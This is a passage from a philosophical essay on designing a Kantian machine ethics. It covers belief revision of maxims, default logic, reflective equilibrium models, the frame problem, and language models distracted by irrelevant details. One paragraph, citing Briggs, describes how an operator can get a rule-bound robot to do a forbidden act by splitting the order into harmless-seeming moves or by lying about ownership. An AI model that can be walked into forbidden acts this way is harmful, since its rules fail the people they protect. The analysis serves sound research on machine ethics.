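| Divide the cases by gravity | Keep them unless they reveal a grave danger | Warn people unless the information is confidential and the danger is slight | Karli warns Max |
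| Limit both | Keep them unless they reveal a danger | Warn people unless the information is confidential | Karli may do either |
| Give up D | Keep every confidence | Warn anyone in danger | Karli ought to do both, which is impossible |

The fourth repair is also a decision, though it may look like a way of avoiding one. Wright similarly argues that if judges refused to hear cases in which two laws conflict, they would in effect be enforcing a new rule that whatever the person chose was legal. She thinks such a rule might be just, but only if a public authority adopts it openly.

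AGM does not determine which of these repairs to make, and the usual aim of losing as little as possible can lead to a silly one. If Jan spoke to Karli on a Wednesday, the machine could replace m1 with "keep every confidence that reveals no danger, and every confidence that somebody tells you on a Tuesday". This preserves more of m1 than the first repair in the table and is consistent with everything Karli knows. The entrenchment ordering has to exclude it, so somebody must already have judged that danger matters here and that the day of the week doesn't. The rules of moral salience that Herman describes would be one source of this judgment.

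The Supreme Court of California faced the same choice in 1976. A patient had told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, a student, and then killed her. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger, which may mean warning her. Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that the ruling would make patients less willing to seek treatment and to speak openly.

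Clark's objection supplies the kind of fact that the universal law test needs. Take the maxim "I will promise secrecy so that people confide in me, and break the promise only to prevent serious harm". If everyone who promised secrecy acted on this maxim and people stopped confiding, the promise would no longer serve its purpose and the maxim would fail on the practical reading. It seems more likely that most people would go on confiding, because few secrets involve serious harm, and in that case the maxim passes with its exception. The test can therefore help choose a repair, which belief revision cannot do by itself.

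### Refusing a new maxim

The success postulate is reasonable if the new item is a fact Karli has observed, since Max's brakes are failing whether or not this fits her principles. But a moral test must be able to reject maxims, and the success postulate requires the machine to accept any consistent maxim and give up whatever conflicts with it. If Karli proposed the maxim of lying for loans, the machine would drop its rule against false promises.

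Logicians who wanted to allow for refusal developed *non-prioritized revision*, in which new information does not automatically take priority over old. It has several forms:

- In *screened revision*, which Makinson proposed in 1997, some sentences are immune. The machine rejects a new sentence that conflicts with them and revises normally otherwise.
- In *credibility-limited revision*, the machine revises only by sentences that belong to a separate set of credible ones, and leaves the store as it was when it receives any other sentence.
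- In *selective revision*, the machine may accept just part of a new sentence, such as "warn anyone in danger unless the information is confidential" instead of "warn anyone in danger".

Credibility-limited revision fits a Kantian machine best, because the designer can define a credible maxim as one that passes the universal law test. If a maxim m passes, the store K becomes K ∗ m; otherwise K is unchanged. The maxim of making a lying promise fails the test, so it is never stored. Two maxims that each pass may still conflict, and the machine then needs some basis for choosing between them.

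Only maxims should be open to refusal on these grounds. If the machine could also refuse facts this way, it could protect m1 and m2 by refusing to believe that Max's brakes are failing. The store would stay consistent and its duties intact, but Max would have an accident. The machine may still doubt a fact for other reasons, such as an unreliable witness.

### The order in which maxims arrive

Now suppose the machine knows from the start that some confidences reveal dangers. Given D, it can no longer hold both m1 and m2. Which maxims it ends up with depends on which duty it considers first and on whether it favors old maxims or new ones.

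| Order of arrival | Refuse whatever conflicts with the store | Accept every new maxim |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences, then warnings | Keep every confidence | Warn anyone in danger |
| Warnings, then confidences | Warn anyone in danger | Keep every confidence |

Two machines with the same facts, the same logic and the same policy can therefore give Karli opposite instructions. In the first row, the machine that refuses conflicts rejects the whole maxim of warning people, so Karli has no duty to tell Max about a danger she read about in the newspaper. Selective revision would avoid this unnecessary loss, but the later maxim would still get the exception.

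The effect becomes stronger with more maxims. Suppose a third candidate is "never reveal what I have read in other people's letters". This is compatible with keeping confidences, but it conflicts with warning anyone in danger, since a letter may reveal a danger. The three maxims can arrive in six orders. A machine that rejects any new maxim that conflicts with a stored one accepts the duty to warn only in the two orders where that duty comes first. In the other four, it accepts the two duties of silence. With ten separate pairs of conflicting maxims, the same machine could end up with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different stores.

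Entrenchment can override the order of arrival, but the entrenchment ordering must itself be updated as the store grows. AGM describes a single change and leaves largely open how the ordering should change afterward. In the 1990s, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, among others, proposed further postulates for repeated revision. These constrain how the ordering may change, but the designer must still decide whether lives matter more than secrets.

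The machine could also keep refused maxims and reconsider the whole collection whenever a new one arrives. It would list every maximal consistent set of maxims, regardless of the order in which they arrived, and choose among these sets on their merits. This requires a standard of merit, and it takes more computation as the collection grows.

Dependence on history is less troubling in law. Wright imagines a self-driving car that cannot brake in time for five people illegally crossing a highway and can avoid them only by killing a motorcyclist in the next lane. Where makers are liable for deaths regardless of fault, she expects them to program the car to swerve, because one death costs less to compensate than five. She expects the car to go straight where victims who were at fault cannot recover damages. She argues that each state may rightfully enforce its own rule, because a legitimate authority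 made each rule and neither violates constitutional standards of justice.

This defense does not apply to maxims. A legislature may choose between two acceptable rules because somebody has to settle what people can demand of one another. But no authority chose the order in which Karli's machine received the maxims it uses to judge whether she may break Jan's confidence. Kant also thinks the moral law is the same for every rational being. If both repairs are permissible, the machine should report that both are. If only one is, the machine should reach it whatever order the maxims came in.

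### Exceptions written into the rules

A designer could keep both duties without rewriting either by writing "keep confidences" and "warn people in danger" as default rules and setting a priority between them elsewhere in the program. In her 2022 chapter, Wright explains why a Kantian might still prefer belief revision for legal duties.

In a simple default logic that Wright describes, p follows from facts F and default rules K if p follows from F together with *every* largest subset of K that is consistent with F. If m1 and m2 are the defaults and f and D are among the facts, the largest subsets are {m1} and {m2}. Silence follows from m1 and telling from m2, so the machine infers neither duty. K does not change, so the machine must handle the same conflict again whenever somebody confides a danger. Belief revision also uses largest consistent subsets, but it chooses among them and records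 the result as a new rule.

Alchourrón rejected defeasible logics for law because he thought they obscured the difference between describing the law and making it. A judge who permits Karli to warn Max has plainly changed a rule that says "keep every confidence". If the rule is instead a default, "keep confidences", the judge may seem only to be working out what it already meant.

Wright thinks Kant has a related reason to prefer revision, although Kant, unlike Alchourrón, believed that law has moral authority partly because of its form. On her reading, Kant would accept that there can be several legitimate bodies of law, each internally consistent, so he should want a logic that shows how a community develops its own body of law toward the strongest and most coherent system of equal freedom. In AGM, every refinement appears in the text of the rules, and the goal is a complete and consistent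 statement of all of them. A defeasible logic may keep rules that seem to conflict indefinitely, because a separate preference ordering stops them from producing a contradiction.

Wright's argument concerns how the rules are written more than what they imply. Alchourrón added an operator, f, that expands a rule's condition to include what the rule's author took for granted. "If somebody confides in you" then means "if somebody confides in you and nothing unusual is going on, such as a danger to someone else". Wright, citing the logician Lennart Åqvist, notes that the two approaches are formally equivalent with this operator. The operator also brings back some of the obscurity that Alchourrón disliked, since a reader cannot see those assumptions in the rule.

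The explicit version has a clear advantage for a Kantian, because the machine can correct its statement of a duty over time without making the duty defeasible. The corrected duty "Keep every confidence that reveals no danger" is strict. If someone tells Karli a harmless secret, no other consideration can outweigh the duty to keep it.

But nobody can finish writing such a rule. Max may already know about the brakes, in which case Karli has no reason to break the confidence. Warning him might make him drive off in a rage. Or the danger might be to Jan herself, who has told Karli about a risky climb she has freely chosen. Each case calls for another clause, and a designer will think of some clauses only after a case arises. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that a rule whose exceptions nobody can list in advance is still a rule.

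A supporter of revision can answer that the list doesn't need to be complete, because the community can amend the rule when a new case appears. A court has time to do this, but Karli may have ten minutes before Max drives away. If her machine has only strict rules and no method of revision ready, its store is inconsistent, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from it. Wright's later programs combine the two approaches by writing known exceptions into the rules and keeping a general qualification for the rest. This seems more practical for a machine that has to act, as long as somebody later replaces the general qualification with a specific exception.

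Revision can also be abused. If Karli wants to visit her cousin in Reykjavik, she could amend the rule against false promises to allow them for that purpose. The store would stay consistent and the exception would be explicit, but she would still be making an exception for herself, as Kant's wrongdoer does. A Kantian machine therefore has to test every amended rule for universalizability, as well as every new maxim.

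### Whether a consistent store is a moral one

In the *Groundwork*, Kant writes that all maxims should harmonize in a possible *kingdom of ends*, a community of rational beings under laws they share. This is harmony among the maxims of everyone as lawgivers, which is much more demanding than consistency between Karli's new maxim and her old ones. A maxim also gains no authority from having been accepted in the past.

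A store of accepted maxims can be consistent and still be vicious. Suppose one rule gives certain families the right to govern, another requires everyone else to obey them, and a third punishes those who refuse. These rules never give anyone contradictory duties. A machine that tested new rules only for coherence with the store would reject a proposal for equal rights because it conflicts with rules accepted earlier.

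Wright's account of Kantian justice requires that rights and duties form a consistent system and that everyone could consent to the laws. The second requirement, not the first, excludes this store. Kant's example of a law that fails the second requirement gives a certain class hereditary ruling rank. The universal law test on the practical reading might miss this fault, because if there are few ruling families and everyone born into one governs, governing still achieves its purpose. So a designer who wanted to exclude the store would need to add the consent requirement or the formula of humanity.

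Coherence among judgments has respectable defenders, however. *Reflective equilibrium* is Rawls's name for a method in which a person adjusts general principles to fit particular judgments, and judgments to fit principles, until they support each other. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), the philosophers Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned it into a formal model that a computer can run. An agent has a set of commitments C, which start out as C₀, and a theory T made up of principles. The model scores a state as a weighted sum:

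Z = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C, C₀)

A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments. S measures how systematic the theory is, so a theory with few principles and many consequences scores high. F measures how faithful the current commitments are to the initial ones. The computer chooses the theory with the best balance of A and S, then adjusts the commitments for the best balance of A and F. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

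For example, suppose Karli initially judges that she should keep quiet about Jan's surprise party, warn a stranger about thin ice, and keep quiet about the brakes. The theory "prevent serious harm, and otherwise keep confidences" explains the first two judgments and contradicts the third. A store that refuses conflicts would reject the theory because of the third judgment. In the model, the theory can score highest because it is simple and fits most of her judgments, and the judgment about the brakes may then be revised. Earlier judgments affect the score, but no single one can rule out a theory. The model considers Karli's judgments together, so their order does not matter.

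Beisbart, Betz and Brun simulated reflective equilibrium on small sets of sentences and found that the model largely behaved as philosophers had expected. In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Freivogel ran simulations from different initial commitments. The agents did not all reach the same result, but they agreed more at the end than at the beginning. This is better than always keeping whichever conflicting maxim was stored first, though a Kantian would want more than increased agreement.

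The three measures also make no reference to other people. A swindler whose initial judgments all favor cheating could account for them with one principle, "take whatever you can get", which would score well on all three. A designer could prevent this by allowing only theories whose principles pass the universal law test. Assuming the swindler's principle fails the test, the model could not use it, however well it fits his judgments.

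## Whether the relevance form of the frame problem returns

The programs described so far are small. Ganascia's Kantian program has eight rules, and Olson's proof about the lying promise uses three background facts. Karli knows many things, from the price of a train ticket to the name of Jan's dog, and when she wonders whether to lie to Jan, she uses a few of them without going through the rest. The *relevance problem*, the wider form that philosophers gave to the frame problem, is how a reasoner can do this.

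### Dennett's robots and Hamlet's problem

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) explains the problem with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had stored the bomb's position, but its program never derived that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

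The designers build another robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just as the robot finishes proving that pulling out the wagon will not change the color of the walls. They build one more, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to the list of things to ignore, and the bomb explodes again. Dennett concludes that an intelligent system has to ignore most of what it has stored without examining it all first.

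The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider after an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, he held that anything could turn out to be relevant, as in science, where there is no limit set in advance on what may bear on a theory. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Some philosophers doubt that the relevance form is still the frame problem. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of the problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, thinks that the philosophers' objections to computational models of the mind are only superficially related to the original problem. They may be right about the name, but a designer still has to get the right facts into the program.

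Logicians have more or less solved the technical version of the frame problem, for example with the inertia rule of the event calculus. The rule lets a program assume that everything not on its list of changes stays the same, which is safe only if the list is complete. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update the position of the cup and of any spoon in it. In the lending example, the program had a rule that discovering the lies makes lenders wary. The inertia rule did not pick out the lenders' beliefs from everything else that universal lying might affect.

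### Where a Kantian machine has to select

Karli's machine has to select what is relevant when somebody writes the maxim, when the program works out the universalized world, and when it compares the maxim with those it has stored.

When Karli asks Jan for the money, it is raining, Jan has just painted her kitchen, and Karli promises to repay by a date in June but does not intend to. Thirty such features, each of which can be included or left out, give 2³⁰ candidate descriptions, or more than a billion. Testing them all would not be enough, because the verdicts would differ and the program would still need a way to determine which description is Karli's.

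In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs shows how a user could exploit this. He imagines a robot whose only ethical rule forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down somebody else's red tower. But if the operator tells it to face the tower and then go straight, it drives through the cans, because it has no rule connecting that movement with the tower's fall. A machine with a rule against false promises could fail in the same way if Karli types "ask Jan for $500 and mention June".

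The universalized world has endless consequences. If everyone in need lies, people say more false things, more calendars contain dates on which nobody pays, and lenders stop lending. Only the last of these affects whether Karli gets her money, and nothing in the universal law distinguishes it from the others.

Hamlet's problem arises here too. Suppose a program with default rules derives, after ten steps, that lenders no longer believe borrowers, so the lying promise fails the test. After fifty steps it derives that lenders have begun to accept watches as security. Karli can now get the money by leaving her watch and falsely promising to come back for it, so the maxim passes. After a hundred steps it derives that lenders have more unclaimed watches than they can sell and have stopped taking them, so the maxim fails again. The verdict depends on when the program stops. A program that uses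 only strict rules could stop at the first contradiction, because no later fact about watches could remove it.

Suppose the machine has stored a thousand maxims, and one of them is never to make friends pay for her holidays. This maxim plainly bears on the lying promise to Jan, but a keyword index would miss it because it shares no important word with "I will borrow money on a false promise to repay". The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point about search engines, which can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. It remains mysterious how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to its task.

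Comparing a new maxim with each of a thousand stored ones takes only a thousand checks, but some conflicts involve more than two items, like the eight narrow maxims of lying that together ended lending. If the new maxim is one of eight, there are about 194 quadrillion ways to choose the other seven from the store. A program can avoid going through them by testing the whole store at once, but then every stored maxim and fact enters the calculation, which the designer hoped to avoid.

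### What it takes to apply a default

Default rules repaired the overstated facts about lenders, but they make it harder to select the relevant facts. To apply the strict rule that whoever is at the bottom of a canal is not at a restaurant, a program needs only to establish that somebody is at the bottom of a canal. To apply the default that a lender believes a promise unless there is reason to doubt it, the program also has to establish that nothing in its entire knowledge base, and nothing that follows from it, gives the lender a reason for doubt.

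In Reiter's default logic, the assumption behind a default has to be consistent with everything the program finally accepts, including the conclusions of other defaults, so the program cannot settle the defaults one at a time. Dennett remarks that people say "other things being equal" to avoid listing the things that have to be equal. A default rule saves the designer from writing that list, but the program still has to check whether anything is unusual.

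Logicians have worked out how hard this is in the worst case. Here "propositional" means that the rules contain no variables.

| System | Question | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional rules without "not" | What follows? | Linear time |
| Propositional answer set programs | Is there an answer set? | NP-complete |
| The same, with "or" allowed in the heads of rules | Is there an answer set? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
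| Propositional default logic | Does some extension contain p? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Propositional default logic | Does every extension contain p? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| First-order default logic | Does some extension contain p? | Undecidable |

If a problem is NP-complete, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Σ₂ᵖ is probably a level harder, since even checking a proposed solution can require the program to solve an NP-complete problem, testing whether sets of formulas are consistent. Π₂ᵖ contains the complementary problems, in which the program has to rule out every counterexample. The computer scientist Georg Gottlob proved the propositional results for default logic in 1992.

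Reiter showed in 1980 that first-order default logic, in which rules may contain variables, is worse still. No procedure can always establish that a sentence does not follow from a set of first-order sentences. A default applies only if no reason for doubt follows, so no program can confirm every correct default conclusion, even with unlimited time. A designer can avoid this problem by limiting the program to a finite list of people and things and replacing each variable with their names, as solvers do with Ganascia's three people.

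These are worst cases, and modern solvers deal quickly with many large programs. But speed doesn't settle whether the program covers the right facts. Suppose an answer set program contains three rules that conclude "Jan has reason to doubt Karli". To derive "not doubt", the solver only has to check that none of the three applies, which takes almost no time. The check is fast because somebody decided beforehand that only three kinds of fact could be reasons for doubt. If Karli has just given away her cat and all her houseplants, Jan might suspect that she is leaving for good. None of the rules covers this, so the solver concludes that Jan has no reason for doubt, however fast it runs.

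Dennett's robots illustrate the same difference. The robot that was still deducing when the bomb exploded might have succeeded with a faster computer. The robot that pulled out the wagon had plenty of time, but its program never connected the bomb with the plan.

### The frame problem as an argument about morality

In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons (2009) argue that the lessons of the frame problem favor the claims that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematize morality and that people do not need such a system to master it. This brings them close to Dancy's particularism.

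The problem seems to support their claim about mastery better than their claim about morality. If people find what is relevant without following rules that a programmer could write down, their moral competence may well work the same way. But a strong chess player also finds good moves without a complete set of rules for finding them, and the rules of chess still define exactly what counts as winning. Similarly, the universal law test could be an exceptionless standard that people apply with a skill nobody can codify.

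Kant accepted something like this. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he argued that a rule for applying rules would need another rule to apply it, so judgment is a talent people can practice but cannot acquire by instruction. A Kantian can therefore agree with Horgan and Timmons about mastery. The designer of a Kantian machine has more reason to worry, because programming the standard into the machine would not give it the skill to apply the standard.

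Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, counts a "moral frame problem" among the main obstacles to implementing traditional theories, both Kantian and utilitarian, in machines. He worries more about how engineers respond. They turn to hybrid and virtue-based designs and judge a machine by its behavior alone, which in his view leaves conscience and accountability out of morality. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, reports that Beavers and the ethicist Wendell Wallach have called for a reinvention of traditional ethics.

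The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify short descriptions of killings and of letting people die as morally acceptable or not. Each description already consisted of a few features, such as the act and its motive. Briggs objects that machine ethics systems in general, including Guarini's networks, assume that the relevant details of a situation are available to them. So Guarini's network bears on whether a machine can weigh features without principles, but leaves open how it would find those features.

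### Whether the agent's purpose limits the search

A Kantian can reply that the test needs far fewer facts than a utilitarian calculation. A utilitarian machine has to add up gains and losses for everyone affected, while the practical reading asks only whether the action still achieves its purpose. The example of the cup supports this reply. If the robot is making tea, the relevant fact is that it can now fill the cup. The bare patch of shelf matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard. A maxim always includes a purpose, and that purpose determines much of what is relevant.

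A program can reason backward from the purpose. Karli gets the money if Jan lends it. Jan lends it if she has it and believes Karli, and Jan believes Karli if she has no reason for doubt. At each step the program looks only at rules that lead to the statement it is trying to prove, so it never derives anything about calendars or kitchen paint. Reasoning this way would have kept the robot from deducing irrelevant facts about walls.

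Backward reasoning would not have saved the robot with the wagon, which had a clear purpose but lacked a connection between that purpose and the bomb. Suppose Jan trusts Karli so completely that she would lend her money even in a society of liars. The lying promise then passes the test. But Jan keeps her savings in a bank that has lent money to thousands of other people. In the universalized world those borrowers all lie, the bank fails, and Jan has nothing to lend, so the promise fails the test. Backward reasoning reaches the bank only if somebody has written a rule about what happens to savings when a bank's borrowers default.

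The agent's purpose helps less with the contradiction in the will. Karli refuses to help anyone for the sake of leisure, but her maxim fails because she may one day need a doctor. A program reasoning backward from leisure might never reach that fact. With Rawls's list of true human needs, it could also search backward from food, rest and education. But each of these depends on many things, any of which universal indifference might threaten.

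The reply also assumes that somebody has written the maxim. A writer who included only what helps the action succeed would mention Karli's deceit but not the poison at the pump.

### Rules of salience, stereotypes and narrow domains

Herman's rules of moral salience could pick out the poison, but a lot depends on how the program uses them. If it checks every fact about the situation for moral salience, it behaves like Dennett's third robot. If it has a hundred rules and looks for a lie, a promise, an injury and so on, the amount of work depends on the number of rules, not the number of facts, which is a real improvement.

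Recognizing a lie, however, requires knowing the context, such as whether the speaker is bluffing at poker. The program then needs rules for recognizing poker games, and these rules have exceptions too, since people can tell real lies during a game. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts". Kant noticed the same regress in rules for applying rules. In people it presumably ends in trained habit, and a designer may hope it ends somewhere in a program too.

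Rules of salience also don't help us work out the consequences of universal adoption. They mark lies and promises, but the consequences depend on facts that nobody would call morally salient, such as that lenders share information with one another.

A stereotype of how lending normally goes might supply those facts. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank proposed that programs use *frames* or *scripts*, descriptions of typical situations that direct attention to certain features and fill in the rest. In a lending script, the borrower promises to repay, the lender believes the promise and hands over the money, and the borrower repays. Dennett objects that such systems do well when the world matches the stereotype but cannot recover gracefully when it does not. The universalized world never matches the lending script, because the test changes the practice the script describes.

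Another reply is to build a Kantian machine for one narrow domain, such as small loans, with perhaps two hundred facts that a committee has approved, few enough for the program to examine every one. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that classical AI had its successes in such domains, where the set of potentially relevant statements is fixed in advance, as in chess.

Briggs chose soda cans as the simplest domain he could find, and even there he kept needing more rules. A red tower may be hidden behind another tower, or a neighboring tower may topple into it. The operator may also lie. If the robot believes everything he says, he can get a forbidden order obeyed by claiming that the former owner gave him the red tower. But a robot that stops believing the operator after the first forbidden order is useless to an honest person who mixed up the towers. A loan officer's machine would have to deal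 with many customers who lie and many who make honest mistakes.

Universalizing a maxim also tends to make facts from outside a closed domain relevant. If every borrower lied, lenders might turn to pawned watches, courts, gossip or private detectives, and a committee listing facts about ordinary small loans would have no reason to mention most of these. Its list would have to be complete for a world the committee has never seen. Even so, a narrow machine that refuses to judge anything outside its list seems safer than a general one, because people can read the whole list and argue about it.

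### Whether a machine may miss what people would miss

A defender of the machine can also point out that, as Dennett himself says, intelligent people often fail to foresee obvious flaws in their plans. A program could search until its time runs out, accept the risk of error, and be no worse off than a person with a few minutes to decide.

Fodor answered that limiting the search doesn't remove the question of relevance, because a designer who sets the limit has already decided what is likely to be relevant. The thesis *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* argues in reply that Fodor's argument depends on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy, and that we should adopt one that reasoners can at least in principle meet.

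The thesis that nobody should demand a perfect search from a machine seems right. Fodor's point about the boundary still holds, though, because a poor boundary does worse than a good one by any standard. Mistakes in selecting relevant facts are also more serious for the universal law test than for many other tasks. A robot can still make tea if it overlooks the spoon in the cup, but a machine applying the test may change its verdict from forbidden to permitted if it overlooks one fact about pawnshops.

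### Language models and irrelevant details

Language models select relevant material without going through a list of things to ignore. When asked what would happen if every borrower lied, a model writes about lenders and trust without first considering irrelevant facts such as the color of the walls. It weighs all the words of the question in parallel, and its training affects the answer without any program retrieving facts one by one. Dennett wrote in 1984 that it was handwaving to hope parallel computers would remove the frame problem, but for everyday questions that hope has turned out better than he had reason to expect.

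But irrelevant details can distract models. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added harmless details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Details of this kind reduced accuracy by up to 65%. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues found that an unrelated remark about how much cats sleep, added to a math problem, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, even in models trained to reason step by step.

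Finding a relevant fact can be as hard as ignoring an irrelevant one. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid a sentence in a text and asked a question that shared hardly any words with it. For example, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly when the text was short and 69.7% when it was about 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Noticing that a stored maxim about friends and holidays bears on a false promise to Jan is a similar task.

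These figures come from models of 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are much more capable, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would make such mistakes. But they do show that selecting relevant information without explicit search is a matter of degree, and that a model can answer fluently and still select badly. People make some of the same mistakes, for example on trick questions.

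If a language model proposes the facts and a solver derives the verdict, the solver cannot detect missing or false facts. The lying promise would also be a poor test of such a system, because philosophers have discussed it for more than two centuries. A model can output the fact that trust would collapse because it appears in the training texts, without having selected it as relevant. A better test would use maxims that no one has written about, with facts about unfamiliar practices, only some of them relevant.

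### Relevance in a world that nobody has observed

In ordinary planning, experience corrects a bad selection of relevant facts. Dennett suggests that people seldom paint themselves into corners partly because they check their progress as they go. The designers of his first robot learned that the wagon mattered when the bomb exploded. A Kantian machine gets no such correction, because the universalized world never comes about. If the program leaves out pawnshops, nobody will discover the omission by seeing them open in a society of liars. Somebody has to imagine that world more carefully, as Sesardić did when he asked about courts and gullible adults.

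It is also not settled what a person may put into the imagined world. Dennett retells a puzzle of McCarthy's in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. Someone suggests walking to a bridge and, when McCarthy's puzzler excludes bridges, suggests a helicopter. The statement of the puzzle doesn't rule these out, but everyone familiar with puzzles knows that they don't count.

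The universal law test has no convention for excluding unstated additions. A critic who says that lenders would hire detectives may be making an illegitimate addition, like a helicopter in McCarthy's river-crossing puzzle, or may have noticed something that Kant missed. Rawls's publicity and perpetuity conditions exclude some proposals, such as that a lender has not heard of the law, but they don't exclude detectives.

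The assumption that most things stay the same is also weaker here. Fodor objected that it suits actions like painting an object better than actions like detonating a bomb. Universal lying wouldn't change the tides or Jan's kitchen, but it might change contracts, friendships, gossip and the work of the courts. The program can rely on inertia for things that don't affect the verdict, like the kitchen, but it has least reason to rely on it for the practices that decide the verdict.

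Loan records from a mostly honest world cannot fill this gap, because they fit the generalization that lenders believe promises just as well as the generalization that lenders believe promises as long as most people keep them. This is an instance of a problem about induction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised.

Dennett distinguishes this from the relevance problem. A robot that knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions would still have to find the one involving the bomb. A Kantian machine faces both problems, because nobody can tell it for certain how lenders would react, and it also has to find which of their possible reactions matter.

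The closest thing to evidence comes from practices that have partly collapsed under abuse. As scammers and salespeople made more phone calls, many people stopped answering numbers they didn't recognize. Phone companies began to mark suspicious calls, and people kept answering calls from friends. A theorist in 1970 who wondered what would happen if most calls were fraudulent would probably have thought about trust, but might not have thought of caller ID.
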